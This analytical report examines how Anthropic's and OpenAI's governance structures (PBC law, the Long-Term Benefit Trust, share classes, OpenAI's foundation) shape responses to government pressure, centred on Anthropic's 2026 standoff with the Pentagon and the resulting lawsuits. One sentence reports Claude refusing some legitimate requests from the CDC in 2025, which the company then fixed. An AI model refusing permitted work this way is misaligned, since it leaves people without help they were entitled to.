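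Stockholders can now afford to sue if they think that Anthropic gave in too easily to officials or that its principles cost too much. Courts would apply the same deferential standard to both claims. People outside the company, such as those whom a government might watch with Anthropic's models, cannot sue under this law because, under section 365, directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit.

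A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. Anthropic has promised to report annually, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the trust. The company still chooses the goals and assesses its own progress towards them.

Stockholders can end PBC status. Delaware once required a two-thirds vote, but since 2020 a board proposal and a majority of the voting stock have been enough, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, registered in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024. The company had not announced the change.

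### Directors may not choose to break the law

The best-known statement of the rule that directors may not break the law is in *In re Massey Energy* (2011), which Strine decided before he became Delaware's chief justice. Massey was a coal company with a long record of safety violations, and a 2010 explosion at one of its West Virginia mines killed 29 people. Stockholders tried to stop the company's sale to a competitor because they feared losing their right to sue the directors on Massey's behalf. Strine let the sale go ahead but took the claims against the directors seriously. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. Directors are disloyal to a company if they knowingly make it seek profit illegally, even if breaking the law would make the company money.

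The reasoning in Massey also applies to PBCs, even though Massey's directors sought profit rather than a public benefit. Delaware allows corporations to form only for lawful purposes, and section 362 does not exempt PBCs. Directors who knowingly defied a valid order under the Defense Production Act would breach their duty of loyalty, however good their cause. They might also have to pay damages themselves, because Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from damages for carelessness but not for knowingly breaking the law.

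The word "knowingly" leaves a board some room to contest an order. Directors who believe, on legal advice, that an order exceeds officials' powers can ask a court to block it, and they probably breach no duty by doing so even if they lose. Ignoring the order while the case is pending is much riskier. The *Massey* rule does not apply to a demand without legal force, so it gives a board no reason to yield to informal pressure.

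### Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. It owns a single share of Class T stock. The share earns nothing, and the trust can use it only to elect and remove the Class T directors, who fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share has no expiry date. The trustees choose their own successors. In October 2026 they were Neil Buddy Shah, the chair; Ben Bernanke, who once ran the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth trustee seat was empty.

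Commentators disagree about how much authority the trust has. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 expressly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. Both can be right if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, reports that the charter in force just before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. As loops understands it, the notice gives the trust time to act through its directors.

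The trustees therefore cannot veto a contract with the Pentagon. They can advise the Class T directors to oppose it, and replace those who refuse. But directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, whoever elected them, so both the original directors and their replacements are free to disregard the trustees' advice. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule giving the board the final say on whether to release a dangerous model. If management has that say by default, the trust's influence over the decision is even less direct.

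It is also unclear who would act if the trustees gave in to officials. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue on their own behalf, so someone else must have the right to enforce it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes Anthropic's lawyers as saying that the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. It also points out that stockholders might well sue trustees who cost them money, but are unlikely to sue trustees who tolerate unsafe but profitable decisions. They would be similarly unlikely to sue trustees who let the company accept a lucrative government contract against its principles.

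### The shares of founders, employees and investors

At the listing, Anthropic's seven founders received their own safeguard through Founder LLC, a company they belong to that holds one share of Class F stock. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. Public investors hold Class A shares, with one vote each. Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold mainly Class N shares, which normally have no vote. Lichtenberg notes the S-1's warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote.

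The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote it. If they cannot, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders, so a deadlock among the founders over a government demand could let investors decide any question put to a stockholder vote.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL reports that when Class F lapses, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. Companies once commonly used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer had to win several annual elections to replace the board. Staggered terms would delay an investor who wanted to install more compliant directors, but they wouldn't delay the trust unless the rules also limit when it can remove its own directors.

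Anthropic employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry a vote on only a few matters. Anyone who leaves for a competitor loses them, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). This is a sensible precaution after the staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023, because employees who left together for a rival would lose their votes, although Anthropic would still lose their skills.

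### Who can overrule the trust

One of the four Class T directors is "designated", according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. When the trust appoints this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and put the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent, but it exempts companies in which a single holder elects most of the board, as the trust does.

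The trust freely chooses three directors, the founders choose three, and the designated seat may decide which side has a majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from his reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That fits the rule for the designated seat, though the trust would keep its other three directors and could presumably propose another candidate. A long deadlock over the seat would favour management if the tie-break rule in the charter before the listing still applies. Under that rule, the chief executive broke ties on the board as long as he was a director without a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei would have the deciding vote if the seat were empty and the board split three to three.

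The trust had already let something similar happen. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still vacant in late October. In those months the trust's appointees made up half of the sitting board. The rules still entitled the trust to a majority, but it had not appointed a replacement.

Investors may also be able to override the trust. When Anthropic announced it in 2023, the company said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Critics complained that Anthropic had not published the thresholds. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

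Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School call the override a "kill switch" and see some merit in it. Their paper, the subject of Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), argues that guardians who answer to nobody may harm both the investors and the mission, as they believe the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's did. A kill switch limits the damage, but Fried and Reiter concede that it also weakens the guardians. loops checked Anthropic's charter and found that it did not contain the switch. The charter allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders agreed. The switch was therefore probably in the unpublished trust agreement.

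These descriptions of the investors' override all predate Anthropic's S-1, which included the trust agreement, and may not fit the listed company. Whether investors can remove the trust without the founders depends on how the agreement counts votes. If it counts total voting power, they cannot, because the founders hold 50.1 percent and can block any supermajority. If it counts investors separately, a government could threaten the company's sales until enough investors decided that the trust was too expensive to keep. Frightened investors could then take over the election of directors at Anthropic, as they do in the earlier Larkfield example.

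The Class T share could also end up with someone who is not bound to the mission. KSL reports that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But section 365 lets directors strike almost any balance they like, so those provisions would do little to stop a new holder from electing directors with different priorities.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

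The OpenAI Foundation has a simpler and stronger power over directors. It appoints, and can remove, everyone on the board of OpenAI Group, the PBC that runs the business. Its control comes from special rights, not from its minority stake.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on those rights. They had a say in what happened to OpenAI's charitable assets because it began as a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California. California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Delaware's Kathy Jennings agreed, on similar conditions, not to object to the restructuring. One of these conditions is stricter than ordinary PBC law. On questions of safety and security, the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns.

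The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee. Stokel-Walker reports that, under the California memorandum, the committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The power to halt a release is the only one described so far that lets an oversight body stop a decision without first replacing the people who made it. But the committee has to intervene to use it, because in OpenAI's normal procedure an internal group assesses a model's risks and makes recommendations, and then Altman or someone acting in his place decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

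The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Many of the foundation's other directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that people in that position will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thinks the final agreement is better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

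The committee's power to halt releases would help more against some government demands than others. If officials wanted a new model without safeguards, the committee could block its release. If they wanted to use an existing model for more purposes, OpenAI might only have to sign a contract, and the committee would have no release to halt. The committee could still try to treat the new uses as a matter of safety procedure, but the company could answer that a customer's lawful missions are outside the committee's authority. If officials wanted OpenAI to withhold a model, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026, the power to halt releases would not help.

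The attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks its commitments, so public officials can enforce its mission, while Anthropic's arrangements leave enforcement to the company and its stockholders. The attorneys general could also agree to relax OpenAI's terms. Fortune (2026) quoted one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement because its structure was lowering the price of a public offering. Fried and Reiter nonetheless consider OpenAI's structure particularly hard to unwind, because OpenAI began as a charity and regulators are therefore involved in any change.

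### Companies that have a mission and companies that fund one

In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), Ofer Eldar of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School distinguish two kinds of for-profit company by purpose. A "socially oriented" company carries out its mission through its own business, while an "income-generating" one earns money for a charity to spend. Their example of a socially oriented company is Anthropic, whose trust supervises the business and takes none of the profit.

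In their view, OpenAI was once a socially oriented company too, because investors' returns were capped and it was understood that profits would mostly stay in the business and advance the mission there. They compare the restructured OpenAI with Novo Nordisk, IKEA and Carlsberg, competitive companies controlled by foundations that do charitable work. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend income from the business on philanthropy, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to health, disease research and resilience to AI.

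Eldar and Ørberg argue that this distinction is likely to affect how each board thinks about a government contract. OpenAI's directors can present Pentagon revenue as an investment that will eventually help to cure diseases. Anthropic's directors have no such charity to point to, so they must defend the contract as good for safe AI or turn it down. Eldar and Ørberg consider this constraint a strength but also a disadvantage, because a company that can justify fewer contracts may lose ground to competitors as government demand grows.

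The distinction captures a real difference in incentives, but neither company fits it neatly. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider profit on safety questions, and its foundation has a committee that can halt a release, so the foundation's role is not only financial. Charities also stand to benefit from Anthropic's profits. The company has put about 5 percent of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund, which may give money to nonprofits, and each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. Rijo found that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under proxies the charities cannot revoke. Anthropic's leaders could now make the same argument as OpenAI's leaders, that a contract they dislike would pay for something good.

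The distinction also concerns what directors find easy to justify rather than what anyone can make them do. A socially oriented company whose directors sincerely believe that arming a democracy makes AI safer could accept every Pentagon term without straying from its purpose.

### One demand in four companies

Suppose the defence ministry gives Larkfield, an AI company, four days to drop its ban on using its model to select weapons targets. If Larkfield refuses, the ministry will tell every military supplier to stop dealing with it. No statute authorises this threat. Larkfield's response depends partly on the corporate structure its founders chose.

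If Larkfield is an ordinary corporation, the chief executive can accept the new terms without telling anyone outside management, unless the board has reserved such decisions for itself. The board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and the stockholders can replace the board. Directors who want to refuse have to argue that the ban is good for Larkfield's long-term value. PBC status would let them give their real reason for refusing, but the stockholders could still vote them out.

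Suppose Larkfield has Anthropic's structure. Management might have to warn the trust if the ministry wanted a copy of the model, but a change in contract terms may not require notice, and the trustees might hear of it only from a director. By Friday they could probably only give advice. The trustees would be more useful to a chief executive who wanted to refuse, because outside investors worried about a falling share price could not vote in a new majority of directors to dismiss him or her. The chief executive would still be at risk if the trust's own directors lost their nerve or if enough people joined together to use an override.

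If Larkfield had OpenAI's structure, its safety committee could object before Friday, provided it learned of the demand and could show that the new use was a safety matter. The foundation could replace the whole board, which could then replace the chief executive, just as quickly for refusing the demand as for complying with it. Nobody inside the company could stop the foundation, although the attorneys general might ask whether it was still serving its purpose.

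| Larkfield's structure | Who outside management must hear of the demand? | Who may say no? | Who can replace that person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Nobody, unless the board has reserved the decision | Chief executive or board, for the sake of long-term value | The board replaces the chief executive; stockholders replace the board |
| PBC alone | Same | Same people, who may also cite the public benefit | Same |
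| Like Anthropic | The trust, if the demand involves transferring a capable model and the rule before the listing still applies | Chief executive or board; the trust can only advise | The board replaces the chief executive; the trust replaces four directors, one of them subject to a possible employee vote; the founders replace three |
| Like OpenAI | The safety committee, if its review covers the change | Chief executive or board; the committee, on safety matters | The board replaces the chief executive; the foundation replaces the board |

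In all four versions, the letter goes to the chief executive, who can agree to its demands before most of the other people listed in the table have heard of it. Trusts and foundations act mainly by choosing people, which takes longer than signing a contract. They are therefore better at protecting a chief executive who wants to refuse than at restraining one who wants to comply. A company could narrow this gap by barring anyone from changing a use restriction at a government's request until the oversight body has seen the request in writing.

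If the ministry obtained a valid order instead, *Massey* would put all four versions of Larkfield in the same position.

### New points of pressure

Giving more people authority over a company also gives a government more people to pressure. OpenAI's foundation is more exposed than Anthropic's trust because it has so much to lose. At the $1 trillion valuation that Eldar and Ørberg mention for a possible public offering, the foundation's 26 percent stake would be worth about $260 billion, so a threat to its tax exemption would be serious. The same threat would put little pressure on Anthropic's trust, which receives no dividends to tax.

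OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general might help it resist federal pressure, because it could tell federal officials that it had made binding promises to those states. But those promises would not excuse it from a valid federal order, and the agreements also give state officials influence over the company. An attorney general whose consent OpenAI needed for its next restructuring could ask for concessions unrelated to charity.

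Anthropic could not go public until the Securities and Exchange Commission allowed its registration to take effect, and a long delay would have been costly. The agency does not seem to have held it up, since the shares began trading 24 days after Anthropic filed the S-1 publicly. The listing has also left the company with commercial terms that officials could exploit indirectly. Rijo found that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, so a government that drove away Anthropic's customers might also reduce its funding. This threat is less serious while Anthropic has plenty of cash, and Mowshowitz put its reserves at $131 billion.

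The trustees may be the easiest people to influence. There are at most five, and Frazier called the reliance on so few people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Fontaine's think tank works on national security, and Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on the subject. Their experience should help them tell a real security need from a pretext, but both do work that depends on good relations with officials. When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that trustees would serve one-year terms. If that is still the rule, a government could get a more cooperative board by letting the trustees know whom it would like to see fill the next vacancy, without abolishing the trust or changing its charter.

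## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop two use restrictions, and threatened to cut it off from military suppliers if it refused. Anthropic kept both restrictions, and listed its shares on the Nasdaq nearly nine months later. The public evidence suggests that Anthropic's chief executive made the decision to refuse, but there is very little evidence about the role of its trust or board.

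### From supplier to dispute

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, and most of its facts are undisputed. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon security agency cleared Anthropic to support top secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

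Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

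In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every use restriction and accept an all-lawful-uses term that would also cover contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Hegseth made the all-lawful-uses term standard for the Pentagon's AI contracts and promised less "utopian idealism" and more "hard-nosed realism".

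The emails stayed polite, but the two sides also argued in public. In a long essay published in January, Amodei called for firm limits on the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. He discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. According to news coverage, Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might instead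 use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on Thursday. On Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and his ban on commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors.

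Officials wrote down their reasons afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the letter the same day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and on 9 March Anthropic sued.

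### What each side wanted

The Pentagon presented the dispute as one about who commands the armed forces. It said in a statement that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of a critical capability (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Michael objected that Anthropic's terms would restrict the military more than the law does. Hegseth accused "unelected tech executives" of seeking a veto over military operations.

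Michael could point to two incidents. He later told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to an officer in the middle of an operation, having to phone a supplier for permission is a veto, however quickly the supplier agrees. In the other incident, an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and nobody has shown that Anthropic tried to stop it. Even so, officials had some reason to worry about what a disapproving supplier might do next, because the United States was about to go to war with Iran.

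Michael also warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. That part of the case was weak, and the government offered no evidence against Anthropic's testimony that it could not access or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government also cited Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

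In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the two bans on different grounds. For the ban on mass surveillance, he argued that current law permits too much of it. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. If he is right about the law, a promise to obey it would not have met his concern.

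His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. He wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's models make too many mistakes to select and attack targets without a person involved. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but said it had not accepted. Anthropic could therefore drop this ban as models improve, whereas lifting the ban on surveillance would require a change in the law or in Anthropic's values.

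Amodei also wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, neither ban had yet interfered with the military's use of Claude. If so, the two sides were fighting over future uses and the principle of who may rule them out. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have ended the dispute without settling the principle.

### Who made the decision

Amodei negotiated the terms, attended the meeting with Hegseth and put his name to the refusal. Neither the district court's chronology nor the press reports from those weeks mention a board vote, advice from the trustees or any action by the directors the trust had elected. The board may well have discussed the threat in private. The directors probably consented to Amodei's refusal, since any who strongly disagreed could have tried to overrule him. Their consent does not show that they would have stopped him if he had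 wanted to sign, which the trust is supposed to make possible.

During the standoff, the trust's appointees did not yet form a majority of the board, so the trust could not have forced a decision through them even if they had all agreed with the trustees. They became a majority a few weeks later, in April 2026, when the trust added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

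Anthropic told the court that dropping the two bans "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". PBC status allowed its directors to treat that as a sufficient reason to refuse. But the directors of an ordinary corporation could have defended the same choice on commercial grounds, because yielding might have driven away staff and customers.

Eldar and Ørberg, writing for Bloomberg Government, suggest that the different structures of Anthropic and OpenAI may help explain how each responded to the Pentagon. Anthropic's refusal fits their theory, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that Amodei meant what he had been writing about surveillance and weapons. Board minutes, or a statement from the trustees about what they advised, might show which explanation is closer to the truth.

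#### Investors

There is more evidence of investors' involvement than of the board's. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) cites seven people familiar with the talks between Anthropic and its backers. Amodei had discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, and executives had heard from the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq. Some investors contacted people they knew in the administration. They wanted above all to prevent a ban that applied to every Pentagon contractor. Several blamed Amodei for antagonising officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

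*Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Anthropic's large backers had stayed publicly silent and that the company had come up when Amazon CEO Andy Jassy met Hegseth. Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side, according to *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026). Amazon's own government business gave it reasons to stay out of the dispute.

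Mathews spoke to six of Anthropic's nearly 300 investors and found them divided. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the company's position but warned that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing and would have thought so even if it had cost the company money.

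The structure may have helped by leaving unhappy investors with few options. According to loops, in October 2026, before the listing, holders of preferred stock elected one of the seven directors, and holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. If the same was true in March, investors had no quick way to install a more accommodating chief executive. No report suggests that any of them tried, or that anyone proposed using the override against the trust. A founder with enough votes in an ordinary company would have been just as hard to remove.

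#### Employees

The same investors told Reuters that Amodei could not be seen to give in without alienating a core group of employees, as well as consumers who had come to Anthropic because of his stand. The staff seem to have protected the mission without any formal power. OpenAI's employees defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave, whereas at Anthropic the possibility that employees might leave made it harder for the company to accept the Pentagon's terms. That protection depends on what employees believe, and the reports do not describe any organised action by Anthropic's staff.

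### Support from other companies' staff and from investors

On 27 February, before the deadline, groups of workers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft published an open letter. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, they connected Anthropic's stand to their own campaign for more openness about what their employers sell to agencies involved in deportations. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, signing in a personal capacity. In the California case, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers.

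A group of investors that consider social aims as well as returns also filed a brief. The group included the Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, Candide Group and Mission Driven Finance, but not Amazon, Lightspeed or Iconiq. Anthropic therefore received more open support from investors who shared its outlook than from its largest investors.

Other briefs came from former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and civil liberties groups with very different politics. Technology trade associations also filed briefs because their members feared similar treatment. One, the Information Technology Industry Council, had already written to Hegseth without naming Anthropic. OpenAI, which had just agreed to its own classified deal with the Pentagon, also opposed the designation.

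Microsoft may have given Anthropic the most practical help. Its lawyers concluded that Hegseth's announcement still allowed it to work with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Lockheed Martin, which depends far more on the military, said it would follow the government's direction and use other models.

Many of these allies were defending themselves, because a penalty affecting every military contractor threatened much of the industry. Their support did not result from any clause in Anthropic's charter, and fewer of them would have had a reason to get involved if the Pentagon had only ended the contract.

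### What the refusal cost

Mathews cites an estimate that the contract was worth only about 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, and the true share was probably lower because the $200 million was a maximum spread over two years. Anthropic was much more worried about losing business from other customers. It told the court that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

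The Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies stopped using Claude within days. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the designation meant for them. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and said it would no longer depend on a single provider.

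The larger losses did not appear in Anthropic's accounts. The company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, a firm that tracks private companies, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025.

| Period | Revenue |
|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion |

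Investors also continued to back Anthropic. They valued it at $380 billion shortly before the dispute and, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, at $965 billion in a funding round about three months after the designation. Mowshowitz calculates from the S-1 that Anthropic has raised $141 billion in total.

These figures do not show that refusing was good for business. Consumers responded to the refusal, and more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March. But businesses supplied about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which was already growing very fast and might have grown faster without the dispute. The court in California suspended Trump's and Hegseth's measures on 26 March, when the ban on dealing with Anthropic had been in force for about four weeks, so the ban's full effect remains unknown.

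Some of the harm to Anthropic may still be to come. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and said customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

### A change of safety policy in the same week

On 24 February, the day of the meeting with Hegseth, Anthropic also replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. The new version dropped the unilateral commitment in earlier versions to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind. Anthropic said that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. Mowshowitz found a similar position in the S-1, where the company treats slowing down as something the whole industry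 would have to do together.

The timing is the only evidence linking the change in the scaling policy to the government. The Pentagon's known demands all concerned how it could use Claude, and none mentioned the scaling policy. Anthropic was probably preparing such a revision well before Hegseth set his deadline. Competition explains the change well enough, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein predicted that no charter could remove competitive pressure.

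Anthropic consults the trust about changes to this policy, so the trustees had a formal say that week when the company loosened a commitment in it. No known rule required Anthropic to consult them about the contract terms the Pentagon wanted, and they apparently had no formal say when the company kept a commitment by refusing those terms.

### Did Anthropic withstand the pressure?

Anthropic kept the commitments that the government tried to make it abandon through threats. It had given up most of its other restrictions on military use during the negotiations, but under the legal baseline used here, those were concessions to a customer bargaining hard. The first recorded threat of a designation came on 24 February, and Anthropic kept the two bans after it. Talks continued into March, and Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that they concerned ways of serving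 the Pentagon without lifting either ban. He changed his tone more than his terms, apologising for how he had written an angry memo after the press obtained it. In the memo, he had told staff that the government was punishing Anthropic for failing to praise Trump.

Anthropic survived the dispute comfortably. It helped that the company depended on the Pentagon far less than the Pentagon's other suppliers do and had just raised $30 billion. A company that sold half its output to the armed forces could not have waited for a court as Anthropic did. The dispute continues, because in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a related designation and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

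The dispute left Anthropic's oversight arrangements formally intact. The trust kept its powers and gained its board majority while the dispute continued. The founders gained their voting majority later, with the stock market listing, and nothing connects it to the government. There is also no evidence that officials influenced the choice of trustees. Anthropic announced that two of the original trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had completed their terms by the time Cuéllar joined. Cuéllar has since become the company's first chief global affairs officer, and a trustee who may later work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its management.

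## What the courts protected and what they did not

Anthropic challenged the government's measures in two lawsuits. It won in California, where a judge found that officials had punished the company for its speech, but lost in Washington, where an appeals court let the Pentagon keep excluding Claude. In both cases Anthropic relied on rights that any government contractor has, and nothing suggests that its charter or trust affected either result.

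### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes at once, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. A company excluded under section 4713 has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Section 3252 has no such provision, so Anthropic challenged that designation in a federal trial court in San Francisco. The same suit also challenged President Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

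Splitting the dispute this way favoured the government. Either designation alone could keep Claude out of important Pentagon work, so Anthropic had to win both cases to get back in.

### Judge Lin's rulings in California

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for a plaintiff who is likely to win and would suffer serious harm before the case is decided. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), she used the word "Orwellian" in her 43-page opinion and quoted the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press".

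The injunction restored the situation before Trump's announcement on 27 February. It did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, made the protection permanent. She decided the case without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered.

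#### Retaliation for speech

A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same thing without the speech.

Lin did not accept the government's argument that there had been only a contract negotiation and no speech. The Supreme Court has recognised that bargaining between a state and its employees' unions can raise matters of great public concern, and in *Vullo* it rejected the idea that pressure on business relationships involves no expression. Anthropic had told officials and the public what its limits were and why, and it was addressing how far the state should use advanced AI, a much broader subject than the terms of one contract.

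To determine the government's motive, Lin relied mainly on what officials had written. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael, in his risk memorandum, treated the company's public quarrel with the Pentagon as a reason not to trust it. The timing also counted against the government, because no one at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute reached the press, and Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei published his refusal.

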